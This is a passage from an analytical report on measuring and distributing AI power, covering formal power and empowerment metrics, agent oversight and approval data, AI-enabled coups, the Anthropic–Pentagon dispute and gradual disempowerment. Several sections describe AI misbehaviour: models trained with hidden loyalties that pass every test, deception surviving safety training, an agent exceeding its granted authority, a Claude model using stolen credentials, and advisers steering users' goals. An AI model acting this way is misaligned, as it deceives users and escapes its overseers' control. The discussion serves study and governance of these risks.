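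### When approval becomes automatic

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check, which allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, would replace manual approval as the default on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the setting to most of its Claude apps. Millions of decisions about autonomy now depend on one company's choice of default, so a rise in automatic approval after August may be weak evidence of users' trust.

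The change may still have made the agent safer. In Anthropic's tests, people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check caught 89%. In real use, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The real-use figures are harder to interpret because people may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

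Many users say they want to keep the final decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), one participant wanted an AI system to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". How much autonomy software developers give agents seems to be largely a matter of personal judgement, so an agent's task is a poor guide to how closely they supervise it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy for testing and 34% did so for planning, but that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities.

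How closely people watch agents also depends on time and fatigue, according to interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Fatigue matters more as use grows, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool.

Approval can also fail when people are paying attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment with a fictional assistant that sometimes went beyond what the user had asked. Participants who reviewed its actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Those who had written their own permission rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, perhaps because they assumed the rules had already removed anything dangerous. A company that counted approvals would have recorded all of these approved actions as supervised.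 The comparison between the two groups was exploratory and no real money or data was at stake, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary work.

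## Whether power can be written as a function of intelligence and agency

To calculate a system's power from its test scores and level of autonomy, we would need a formula that combines them. The obvious candidate is power = intelligence × agency, which fits the intuition that a system will achieve little if it never acts or understands nothing, however high it scores on the other factor. Testing this formula requires a separate way to measure power, and researchers have proposed several.

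### The value of the best reachable future

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one to another, and they represent a goal as a reward for being in each state. Since nobody may know what goal an agent will have, they average over many possible goals. For each one, they work out how much reward a perfect player could collect from the agent's current state s:

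POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the perfect player's expected total reward, R(s) is the reward for the current state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state's reward, which the agent can't change. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step. Otherwise, the figure would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

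Suppose each state's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that chooses perfectly and can move immediately to any of k states and stay there will pick the one with the highest reward. The chance that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so the highest reward averages k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for two states and 3/4 for three.

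Because POWER assumes perfect play, it doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence. A grandmaster and a beginner have the same POWER in the same chess position. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Some ticket would win, but it seems wrong to conclude that anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win.

They therefore offer another version, which uses the best strategy the agent actually knows. In their example, an agent can go left, where there are two end states that are both easy to find, or right, where there are three. Two of the three on the right are almost impossible to find, because each requires one exact action out of an astronomical number. With rewards drawn as before, an agent that hasn't found those actions has a power of 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right, while a perfect planner has 2/3 and 3/4. Which position gives more power therefore depends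 on how much the agent understands. A formula that multiplies a score for intelligence by a score for affordances can't reproduce this, because it would rank left and right the same way for both agents.

POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to be switched off, the most powerful state would be the one in which the agent was off. Turner and colleagues deal with this by swapping rewards between states in every possible way. They prove that if one state offers everything another does, and more, it has more POWER than the other under at least as many of these swaps as it has less.

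*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops some of their assumptions about goals and reaches a more limited conclusion. Power is useful for many goals, but often nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about what it wants. A judge and a surgeon, for example, can each do things the other can't. Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

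### Influence measured in bits

A corkscrew is worth owning even if you have no bottle to open tonight. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure that involves no goals at all. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it later senses:

empowerment = maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later state)

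Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning the actions would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the later state. If each action has only one possible result, knowing the action removes all of the observer's uncertainty. The information is then greatest when all the results are equally likely, and empowerment is log₂(n) bits for n distinct results. Four results give 2 bits, and each doubling adds one more. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates the proof that only the number of reachable states matters in such a world.

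In one of the standard test worlds, an agent on a grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences of actions, but if there are no walls, these lead to only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is about 5.9 bits. Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. If an agent has two buttons, and each produces the other button's result 10% of the time, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

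Like POWER, empowerment describes what an agent could do, whether or not the agent would ever work out how to do it. Measuring it also requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps to look ahead, and Turner and colleagues describe a simple world where the result depends on whether that number is odd or even.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) replaces the best possible behaviour with what the agent actually does, which depends on the model, its prompt, its memories and its written reasoning. The result then depends on the agent's instructions and tools as well as its intelligence. A single score can't separate these contributions, so we can't use it to check whether intelligence and agency multiply to give power.

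### How much a person can achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure that an AI system could try to increase on people's behalf. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried:

human power = log₂ of the sum over goals of V(g)^ζ

Someone who can choose between k goals and be sure of reaching any of them has log₂(k) bits of power, the same as their empowerment. The exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2 in their experiment, gives more weight to outcomes the person can reach reliably. For example, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses with four possible outcomes gives 0 bits, because each outcome can be reached with probability 1/2 and the squared probabilities add up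 to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, whose logarithm is 0.

V(g) allows for a person's mistakes, habits and beliefs about what others will do, so power again depends on intelligence. Suppose someone faces a menu of buttons, each of which achieves a different goal, and is 20 times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one. This person has 1.8 bits of power with 5 buttons and 2.4 bits with 19, which is the maximum for any number of buttons. With 100 buttons they have only 1.5 bits, because they so often press the wrong one. Empowerment would keep rising, to 6.6 bits for 100 buttons. Extra affordances can therefore reduce the power of a person who makes mistakes.

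Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a small simulated world where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. They rewarded a robot only for increasing the person's power and didn't tell it which square was the goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way.

In a newer version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive much of the formula from axioms, for example that unreachable goals add nothing and that a person's power across two unrelated situations is the sum of their power in each. They also prove that in a simple one-step choice, a fully rational person's power is at least their empowerment if ζ is 1. This fails for people who make mistakes. With ζ at 1, the person with 100 buttons would have 4.1 bits of power, compared with 6.6 bits of empowerment.

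*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that the two measures can rank two situations in opposite order. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In the first arrangement, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, but can't reach any goal. Eight choices at each of three steps give 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any of the four goals. Only 13 histories are possible, so empowerment falls to 3.7 bits. An assistant that tried to maximise empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement, even though the person can't reach any goal in it.

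Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. Even there, rankings by empowerment and by a score based on goal attainment had an average correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Like every measure of this kind, POWER depends on someone deciding which differences between outcomes matter. Suppose an agent can choose between two suppliers. If someone counts one supplier as 50 separate outcomes, one for each colour of box, and each outcome gets its own random reward, POWER rises from 0.67 to 0.98, although the agent has gained almost nothing.

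### A planner with limited intelligence

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, adds intelligence back into POWER. A purchasing agent must choose one of k suppliers, whose values to its owner are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent has time to understand only i suppliers, so it effectively chooses among j, the smaller of i and k. With probability g it picks the best of these, and otherwise it picks at random. Here k stands for affordances, i for intelligence and g for goal-directedness.

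A random choice is worth 1/2 on average, so the agent's gain over chance is

gain = g × (j/(j + 1) − 1/2)

| Suppliers it understands (i) | Suppliers it can use (k) | Goal-directedness (g) | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 99 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| 99 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

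Goal-directedness multiplies the other factors, so halving it halves the gain, and an agent without a goal gains nothing however much it understands. Intelligence and affordances limit each other. An agent with three usable suppliers benefits from 96 more only if it both understands them and has access to them. Returns also diminish. Going from one usable supplier to three adds 0.25, while going from three to 99 adds only 0.24.

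The diminishing returns depend partly on the assumption that no supplier can be worth more than 1. In drug research, one discovery may be worth more than all the others together. Suppose the chance that an option is worth more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. A single option is then worth 2 on average, the best of four about 3.7 and the best of 100 about 17.7. Each extra option still adds less than the one before, but the average value of the best option grows without limit. Very high intelligence could therefore add little to power in one field and a great deal in another.

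The function can represent autonomy as the number of decisions an agent makes before someone checks its work. An agent that gains 0.25 on each decision and makes 40 of them gains 10. A better agent that gains 0.49 on each decision, but makes only five because it has to wait for approval, gains 2.45. This calculation assumes that the decisions are separate and that a bad one doesn't ruin the rest, which isn't true of long jobs where one mistake is enough to cause failure.

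The model treats intelligence as a single number, which is too simple because, as Turner and colleagues' example showed, it matters which options an agent understands as well as how many. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes limited competence with two numbers, the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent and the greatest depth of goal for which that rate holds. For example, an agent might be almost perfect at two-step goals but useless at twenty-step ones. Adding depth would make the model more realistic, but a low enough limit on either intelligence or affordances would still keep the gain small.

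### Testing the proposed formulas

In the illustration, the formula power = intelligence × agency holds for goal-directedness, and for autonomy when decisions are separate. It fails for affordances because it implies that doubling intelligence always doubles power, but an agent that already understands all its options gains no power from understanding more.

The formula also counts intelligence twice if agency includes it, as it does in Bengio and colleagues' definition. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence causes a similar problem because it is close to a definition of power. The formula makes a distinct claim only if the definitions of intelligence, agency and power don't overlap.

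Multiplication also needs scales with a true zero. Suppose one system scores 4 for intelligence and 1 for agency, and another scores 1 and 3. The products are 4 and 3, so the first system seems more powerful. IQ has no true zero, and if intelligence is measured on a similar scale, adding 2 to every intelligence score wouldn't change what the scores mean. But the products would then be 6 and 9, and the second system would seem more powerful.

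The Delegation Risk Framework's *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* states instead that effective capability = power × agency, which makes power an input rather than the result. The formula appears on a website, not in a published paper, and the pages that present it name no author or institution. The site defines power as how well a system could achieve goals on average, much as Turner and colleagues do. It defines agency as how well a simple goal explains the system's behaviour, which is close to MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The site then multiplies effective capability by misalignment to get "delegation risk", and uses this to argue for "strong tools" with high power and low agency.

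The Delegation Risk Framework's *Worked Examples* scores power from 0 to 100 and agency from 0 to 1. These scores are the site's own estimates, not measurements.

| System | Power | Agency | Effective capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4, answering requests | 35 | 0.35 | 12.25 |
| Hypothetical autonomous agent | 65 | 0.90 | 58.5 |

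These scores don't follow the site's definitions. The goal of giving correct answers explains everything a calculator does, so under the site's definition its agency should be close to 1. The site gives it 0.05 because a calculator doesn't pursue anything. That is sensible, but it means the score is based on something other than the definition.

The power scores also include agency. GPT-4 scores low on acquiring resources because it has "no agency to pursue" them, and the hypothetical agent gets credit for being able to pursue goals autonomously. Multiplying these scores by agency counts it twice, which exaggerates the gap between the two systems. The site uses this gap to argue for keeping agency low.

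The site also ranks systems by effective capability divided by delegation risk. But if delegation risk is effective capability times misalignment, capability cancels out, leaving only 1/misalignment. A calculator and a superintelligence with the same misalignment would get the same rating. In its worked examples, the site avoids this by estimating risk separately in dollars instead of using its own formula for risk.

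### Whose power an answer adds to

Both products are zero for a system with no agency. For a system that only answers questions, zero is roughly right if power means the system's ability to achieve its own goals, but far too low if power means how much the system changes the world.

If the buyer in the supplier example is a human who can order from any of 99 suppliers but has time to understand only three, the buyer's gain over chance is 0.25. If an honest system that only answers questions helps the buyer understand nine, the gain rises to 0.40. The system has no preference between suppliers and gains nothing. Its intelligence adds to the buyer's, and the buyer supplies the goal and the authority to place an order.

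Suppose the system ranks the nine suppliers by a goal of its own, unrelated to what the buyer wants. If the buyer follows its advice 80% of the time, the system's gain by its own standard is 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, more than the buyer achieved alone. Following the advice is no better than chance for the buyer, who gains only from the other 20% of choices, so the buyer's gain falls to 0.05. The system still can't order anything, but the buyer's trust works like an affordance, which a formula that counted only tools and credentials would leave out.

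A power function therefore has to specify whose goals it averages over. The same answer can raise the buyer's power, the system's, or that of a developer who quietly favours certain suppliers, and adding the three together would hide conflicts between them. Heitzig and Potham avoid this ambiguity by measuring only human power, but they note that a robot could increase a person's power while gaining even more itself. For example, it might do research and share all its findings, including some that only it could understand.

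### Authority, resources and rivals

In the illustration, authority limits which options an agent may use. If the purchasing agent understands all 99 suppliers it can order from but has permission to use only nine, it gains 0.40 by obeying and 0.49 by disobeying. Its power includes all 99 options. Exceeding its authority could gain it an extra 0.09, so an owner who wants to remove that incentive has to cut off the other 90 suppliers, not just forbid them. The Delegation Risk Framework defines authority as what an agent both can and may do, which excludes permission it can't use. The site has a separate term, "granted authority", for everything the agent may do.

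Resources are harder to include, because controlling them is not the same as being able to achieve one's goals. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of power. Resource control is the ability to direct things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. Goal-robust power is being well placed to reach one particular goal whatever happens, as a chess player is when they control the centre of the board. Goal-agnostic power is being likely to succeed at a wide range of goals, which is what POWER is meant to measure.

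The US president has enormous resource control but only moderate goal-agnostic power, because the job makes some goals harder to achieve, such as becoming a professional baseball player or avoiding the press. Levinstein and Rushing argue that resource control matters most for human survival, and that having the other two kinds of power doesn't imply having it. An AI system that wanted to calculate digits of π might seize chip factories, or it might decide that a healthy human economy was a more reliable source of computers. Its choice would depend on its exact goal and on what it started with besides intelligence, such as internet access, money or a body.

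Counting outcomes can almost entirely miss the power that comes from controlling resources. Someone who can only turn a city's water supply on or off can reliably produce two outcomes, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment. The agent moving around an empty grid has 5.9 bits, but the city's residents would consider the person controlling their water more powerful. A useful measure would have to weight each outcome by how much it matters to the people it affects, and those weights depend on people's needs, not on the agent's intelligence or agency.

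Another problem is that Turner and colleagues' model treats other people as part of the rules of the environment, which works only if they don't change their behaviour in response to the agent. Suppose two firms compete for one contract, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined skill. A firm with skill 2 beats a rival with skill 1 two-thirds of the time. If AI makes both firms ten times as skilled, the first firm's chance is still two-thirds, but if only the rival gets the AI, the first firm's chance falls to one-sixth. In a contest like this, power depends on relative intelligence. When firms aren't competing for the same thing, both can gain from the same improvement, so power *to* do things and power *over* others need different functions.

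Other people can also add to an agent's power by trusting it, as in Patel's examples of powerful politicians. The Delegation Risk Framework proposes measuring influence by adding up other people's power, weighted by how much they trust the agent. This definition is circular because those people's power includes their own influence. Suppose two people each have 1 unit of power of their own and add the other's total power multiplied by a trust level t. Each then has 1/(1 − t) units, which is 2 if t is 0.5 and 10 if t is 0.9. If they trust each other completely, there is no finite answer. When trust is high, small errors in estimating it could therefore matter more than large differences in intelligence.

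### What a power function can represent

A workable function would give the power of a particular person, company or AI system in a particular situation. For each goal that party might have, the function would estimate how well the party would do, given what it understands, what it can reach, how long it can act before someone intervenes and how others would respond. The function would then average those estimates. Intelligence and agency are both inputs, but in general nobody can separate them into two numbers and multiply them.

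Such a function is most useful for comparing deployments that differ in one respect, such as the hospital's sealed and live deployments, which differ only in affordances. It can also show what limits a system's power. Suppose the hospital gives a weak model access to 99 actions because the model understands only three of them. Replacing it with a model that understands all 99 raises the gain in the illustration from 0.25 to 0.49 without any change in permissions. If the hospital had allowed only three actions, the same upgrade would have added nothing.

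That reassurance holds only if affordances stay fixed, which a function of this kind can't guarantee. Suppose two agents start with three ways to act, and in each round, every one that an agent understands opens up one more. After six rounds, an agent that can understand up to nine per round has 48, and one that can understand up to 99 has 192, although their gains were identical in the first two rounds. The Claude model whose code used stolen credentials to get into further systems is an example of one way to act opening up another. How often this would happen against well-defended systems depends on passwords, banks and people's suspicion, none of which can be worked out from the model's intelligence.

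## Who ends up holding the power

The power an AI system creates can shift between its user, its developer and the system itself even while the model and its tools stay the same. Suppose the hospital runs its live deployment for three years. The hospital sets the goal of finding and repairing flaws, and its engineers read a log of every repair. The developer can change the model or cancel the account. In the first year, a cancellation would be only a nuisance, because the engineers could go back to doing the work themselves. By the third year, the hospital has let most of them go, and nobody left can follow the log. The developer can now double its price, and the system's mistakes go uncorrected because no one can question them.

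Who gains from a deployment depends mostly on who sets the system's goals, who sees its outputs, who can revoke access and who could do without the system. Dependence on the system is the easiest of these to overlook, because it doesn't appear in any contract or setting.

### What access adds for users

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers. Workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average when a language model suggested replies. The least experienced gained most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern among small-business owners in Kenya who received an AI adviser. Owners who were already doing well did about 15% better, while those who were struggling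 did about 8% worse.

The results probably differed because the support workers had a narrow job defined by their employer, while the business owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so the percentages are out of date. But better answers won't necessarily help people who can't tell which answer suits their situation.

Average gains can also hide large changes in what someone can do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a small hacking group that can break into familiar systems but gives up on an unfamiliar one. A model that explains the system and helps interpret its logs may make the attack feasible, even though each answer would be acceptable alone. Suppose the attack has five steps, and the group has a 90% chance of completing each of four but only a 5% chance of completing the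 fifth, so the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the model raises the chance at the fifth step to 60%, the attack succeeds about 39% of the time.

Some gains disappear once everyone has them. Großmann points out that sending hundreds of comments or applications to a public body used to take a lot of work, and that many institutions rely on this. If a property developer can send a council 5,000 different letters in favour of a new road, the road's opponents can send as many against it. The council will probably stop reading letters, and a resident who wrote her own will have less influence than before.

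Customers also don't all get the same system. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests, while national security agencies had a separate version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but the CDC's power to use AI for its own work had depended on the company's settings.

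### How AI could help a few people seize power

Anyone who tries to seize control of a country needs other people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and stopping it. The order would be carried out 0.6% of the time. If obedient AI systems took over 90 of the jobs, that would rise to 60%. Real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, but removing most of the people who could refuse would still be dangerous.

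The loyalty could also be hidden. An insider at an AI company might train a model to serve that insider while it appeared to serve its customers. The model could behave normally in every test and act on its loyalty only when the right moment came. If AI systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that deceptive behaviour could survive safety training, which is some evidence that this is feasible. It would be much harder to train a model to recognise the right moment years later, in a situation nobody foresaw.

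Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about exclusive access. If AI speeds up AI research, a few people at one company might control far more capable systems than anyone else, and could use many copies of them to plan, hack and design weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI's discovery of encryption weaknesses was a mild example of exclusive knowledge, though the companies told the government.

To reduce these dangers, developers could train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders test for hidden loyalties and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), by August 2026 AI companies were promoting rival plans in Washington because they disagreed about whether it was safer to spread powerful AI or contain it. Spreading it would make a coup harder but could also help the hacking group. Sharing access among a few overseers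 is a compromise, provided they are independent enough to object.

A commenter on the report's LessWrong page argues that a human coup would also make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the systems then handed power to the plotters, that would be evidence that alignment had worked, but the plotters would get it only after exposing everyone else to the risk of an AI takeover.

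A developer can have great influence without planning a coup. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He thought the governance of these companies, including his own, deserved a lot of scrutiny.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

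How much influence a developer keeps after selling access became a legal question in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

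On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that let the department exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

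In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

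| Means of influence | How much Anthropic had |
|---|---|
| Changing or switching off a deployed model | None, since it had no remote access |
| Seeing how the department used Claude | No direct view |
| Enforcing the usage terms | Only through the contract |
| Training | Shapes what each new version will refuse to do |

Anthropic therefore had little control over a model the department was already running but a lot over the next one. The department could avoid that influence by keeping an old version, but it would fall behind. The appeals court wrote, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The court also said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

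Every developer that trains its customers' next model has the same influence. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. The government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

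The law in the appeals case covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the majority required no bad motive, so a supplier that openly enforces its contract can now count as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented for much the same reason, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

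If the ruling stands, it gives the government considerable power over developers too, because whichever developer replaces Anthropic will know what happened to it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court probably will, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

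Anthropic's restrictions could protect Americans from mass surveillance by their government, but they also let a private company decide which lawful things a military can do. Hegseth's alternative would leave those decisions with officials, who answer to voters and courts but may themselves want the surveillance. A law passed by Congress would have more legitimate authority than a company's terms, and it would bind every supplier.

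### Losing power without a takeover

Power can also pass to AI systems without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated. If AI systems did nearly all the work and their owners paid nearly all the tax, that reason would weaken.

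People who lose power in one area could find it harder to resist losing it in others. Workers who lose bargaining power can normally vote for protection. But companies that no longer need workers could spend more on lobbying, and voters might get most of their information from AI systems that those companies run. Each company or ministry that handed work to AI might have a good reason, such as lower costs or fewer mistakes. Competitors would then have to follow, even if all of them would have preferred to keep people in charge.

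Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning property and having the vote would protect people for long if institutions no longer needed their cooperation. They compare the situation to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. That outcome may not be inevitable, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and police its streets, so its example doesn't show what would happen if institutions could do without people's cooperation.

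The claim that people would lose bargaining power as workers is more convincing than the claim that they would permanently lose all influence. To reverse the process, people would have to notice it while they still had enough influence to act, and aligned AI advisers could help them do that. But an adviser that works for one company will mostly help that company compete.

### Helpful systems that change what people want

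*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI can erode human agency even when it does what people intend. Human agency here means people's power to control their own present and future goals. AI systems can influence people's intentions, though much alignment research treats those intentions as fixed. A system rewarded for satisfying people could therefore earn more reward by steering them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. It wouldn't need to seek power, and its users might feel in control throughout.

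Even a system with no preference can narrow someone's life by accident. Suppose a system recommends painting or music at random each evening, with probabilities proportional to how often the person has done each before, starting from one evening of each. The person always follows the recommendation. In the long run, painting's share of evenings is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a one-in-five chance that the person ends up doing one of the two more than 90% of the time, even though nobody chose that result.

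Mitelut and colleagues simulated truthful, non-coercive systems that made recommendations to people. Small random biases grew, and systems that could affect people's values changed those values drastically, even when other influences were ten to a hundred times stronger. The simulated people were very simple, whereas real people get bored and have friends with other tastes. Habits also narrow people's lives without any AI, but one AI system advises millions of people, so its accidental biases could push them all in the same direction.

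Mitelut and colleagues propose making the preservation of human agency a separate goal, with limits on how far a system may influence people's values. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power is one attempt at such a goal. But Mitelut and colleagues also think AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly judge whether human agency is being preserved. A system that made those judgments would have considerable authority over people, since it could decide that something a person wanted was bad for their agency.

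Großmann goes further, arguing that alignment isn't sufficient for safety even if each system meets an agreed standard. One reason is that aligned systems can form a harmful group. In a study by Shen and colleagues, organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although developers had trained all the models to follow Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that today's safety training doesn't carry over to groups than that perfect alignment would fail to do so.

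Scale is another reason, because even very rare failures add up over billions of uses. Großmann's claim that alignment isn't solvable rests partly on mathematical results about the hardest cases. These results rule out a general procedure for checking every system, but they don't rule out a reliable check of a particular one. The practical advice is easier to accept, since it amounts to monitoring AI's effects after deployment and keeping the people who deploy agents identifiable and accountable.

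### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control without meaning to, but some people think humanity should hand over certain decisions deliberately. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, more people will die if humans refuse its decisions. They compare handing over authority to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

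Mills cited earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Other AI leaders objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that belief in a coming handover was "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety. He added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

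Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

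He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). All of these companies sell systems that take over more work from people, so their products probably differ less than their public positions do.

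Amodei's distinction works well for a single car, because the passenger chooses the destination, sees where the car is going and can take a bus instead. It works less well for a court that uses AI to summarise evidence, then to suggest sentences, then to draft the judgment. Each of these is a task, and a judge still signs the result, but after ten years few judges may be able to reach it unaided. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe consists entirely of such steps. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a future in which "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

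AI development is a difficult case for Amodei's distinction. He said letting AI build successive models too autonomously could make capabilities advance faster than people can control them. Yet Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and speeds up work on the next model. Writing code is a task, but whoever decides what the next model will be like in a sense governs everyone who comes to depend on it.

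### Obedience and its beneficiaries

Limiting a system's agency keeps power away from the system but can leave more of it with whoever gives the orders. Suppose a hospital manager tells the live system to delete the records of a surgical error before an inspection. A human engineer might refuse, but a system with no aims beyond its instructions deletes them. The manager can now do something that used to require another person's cooperation.

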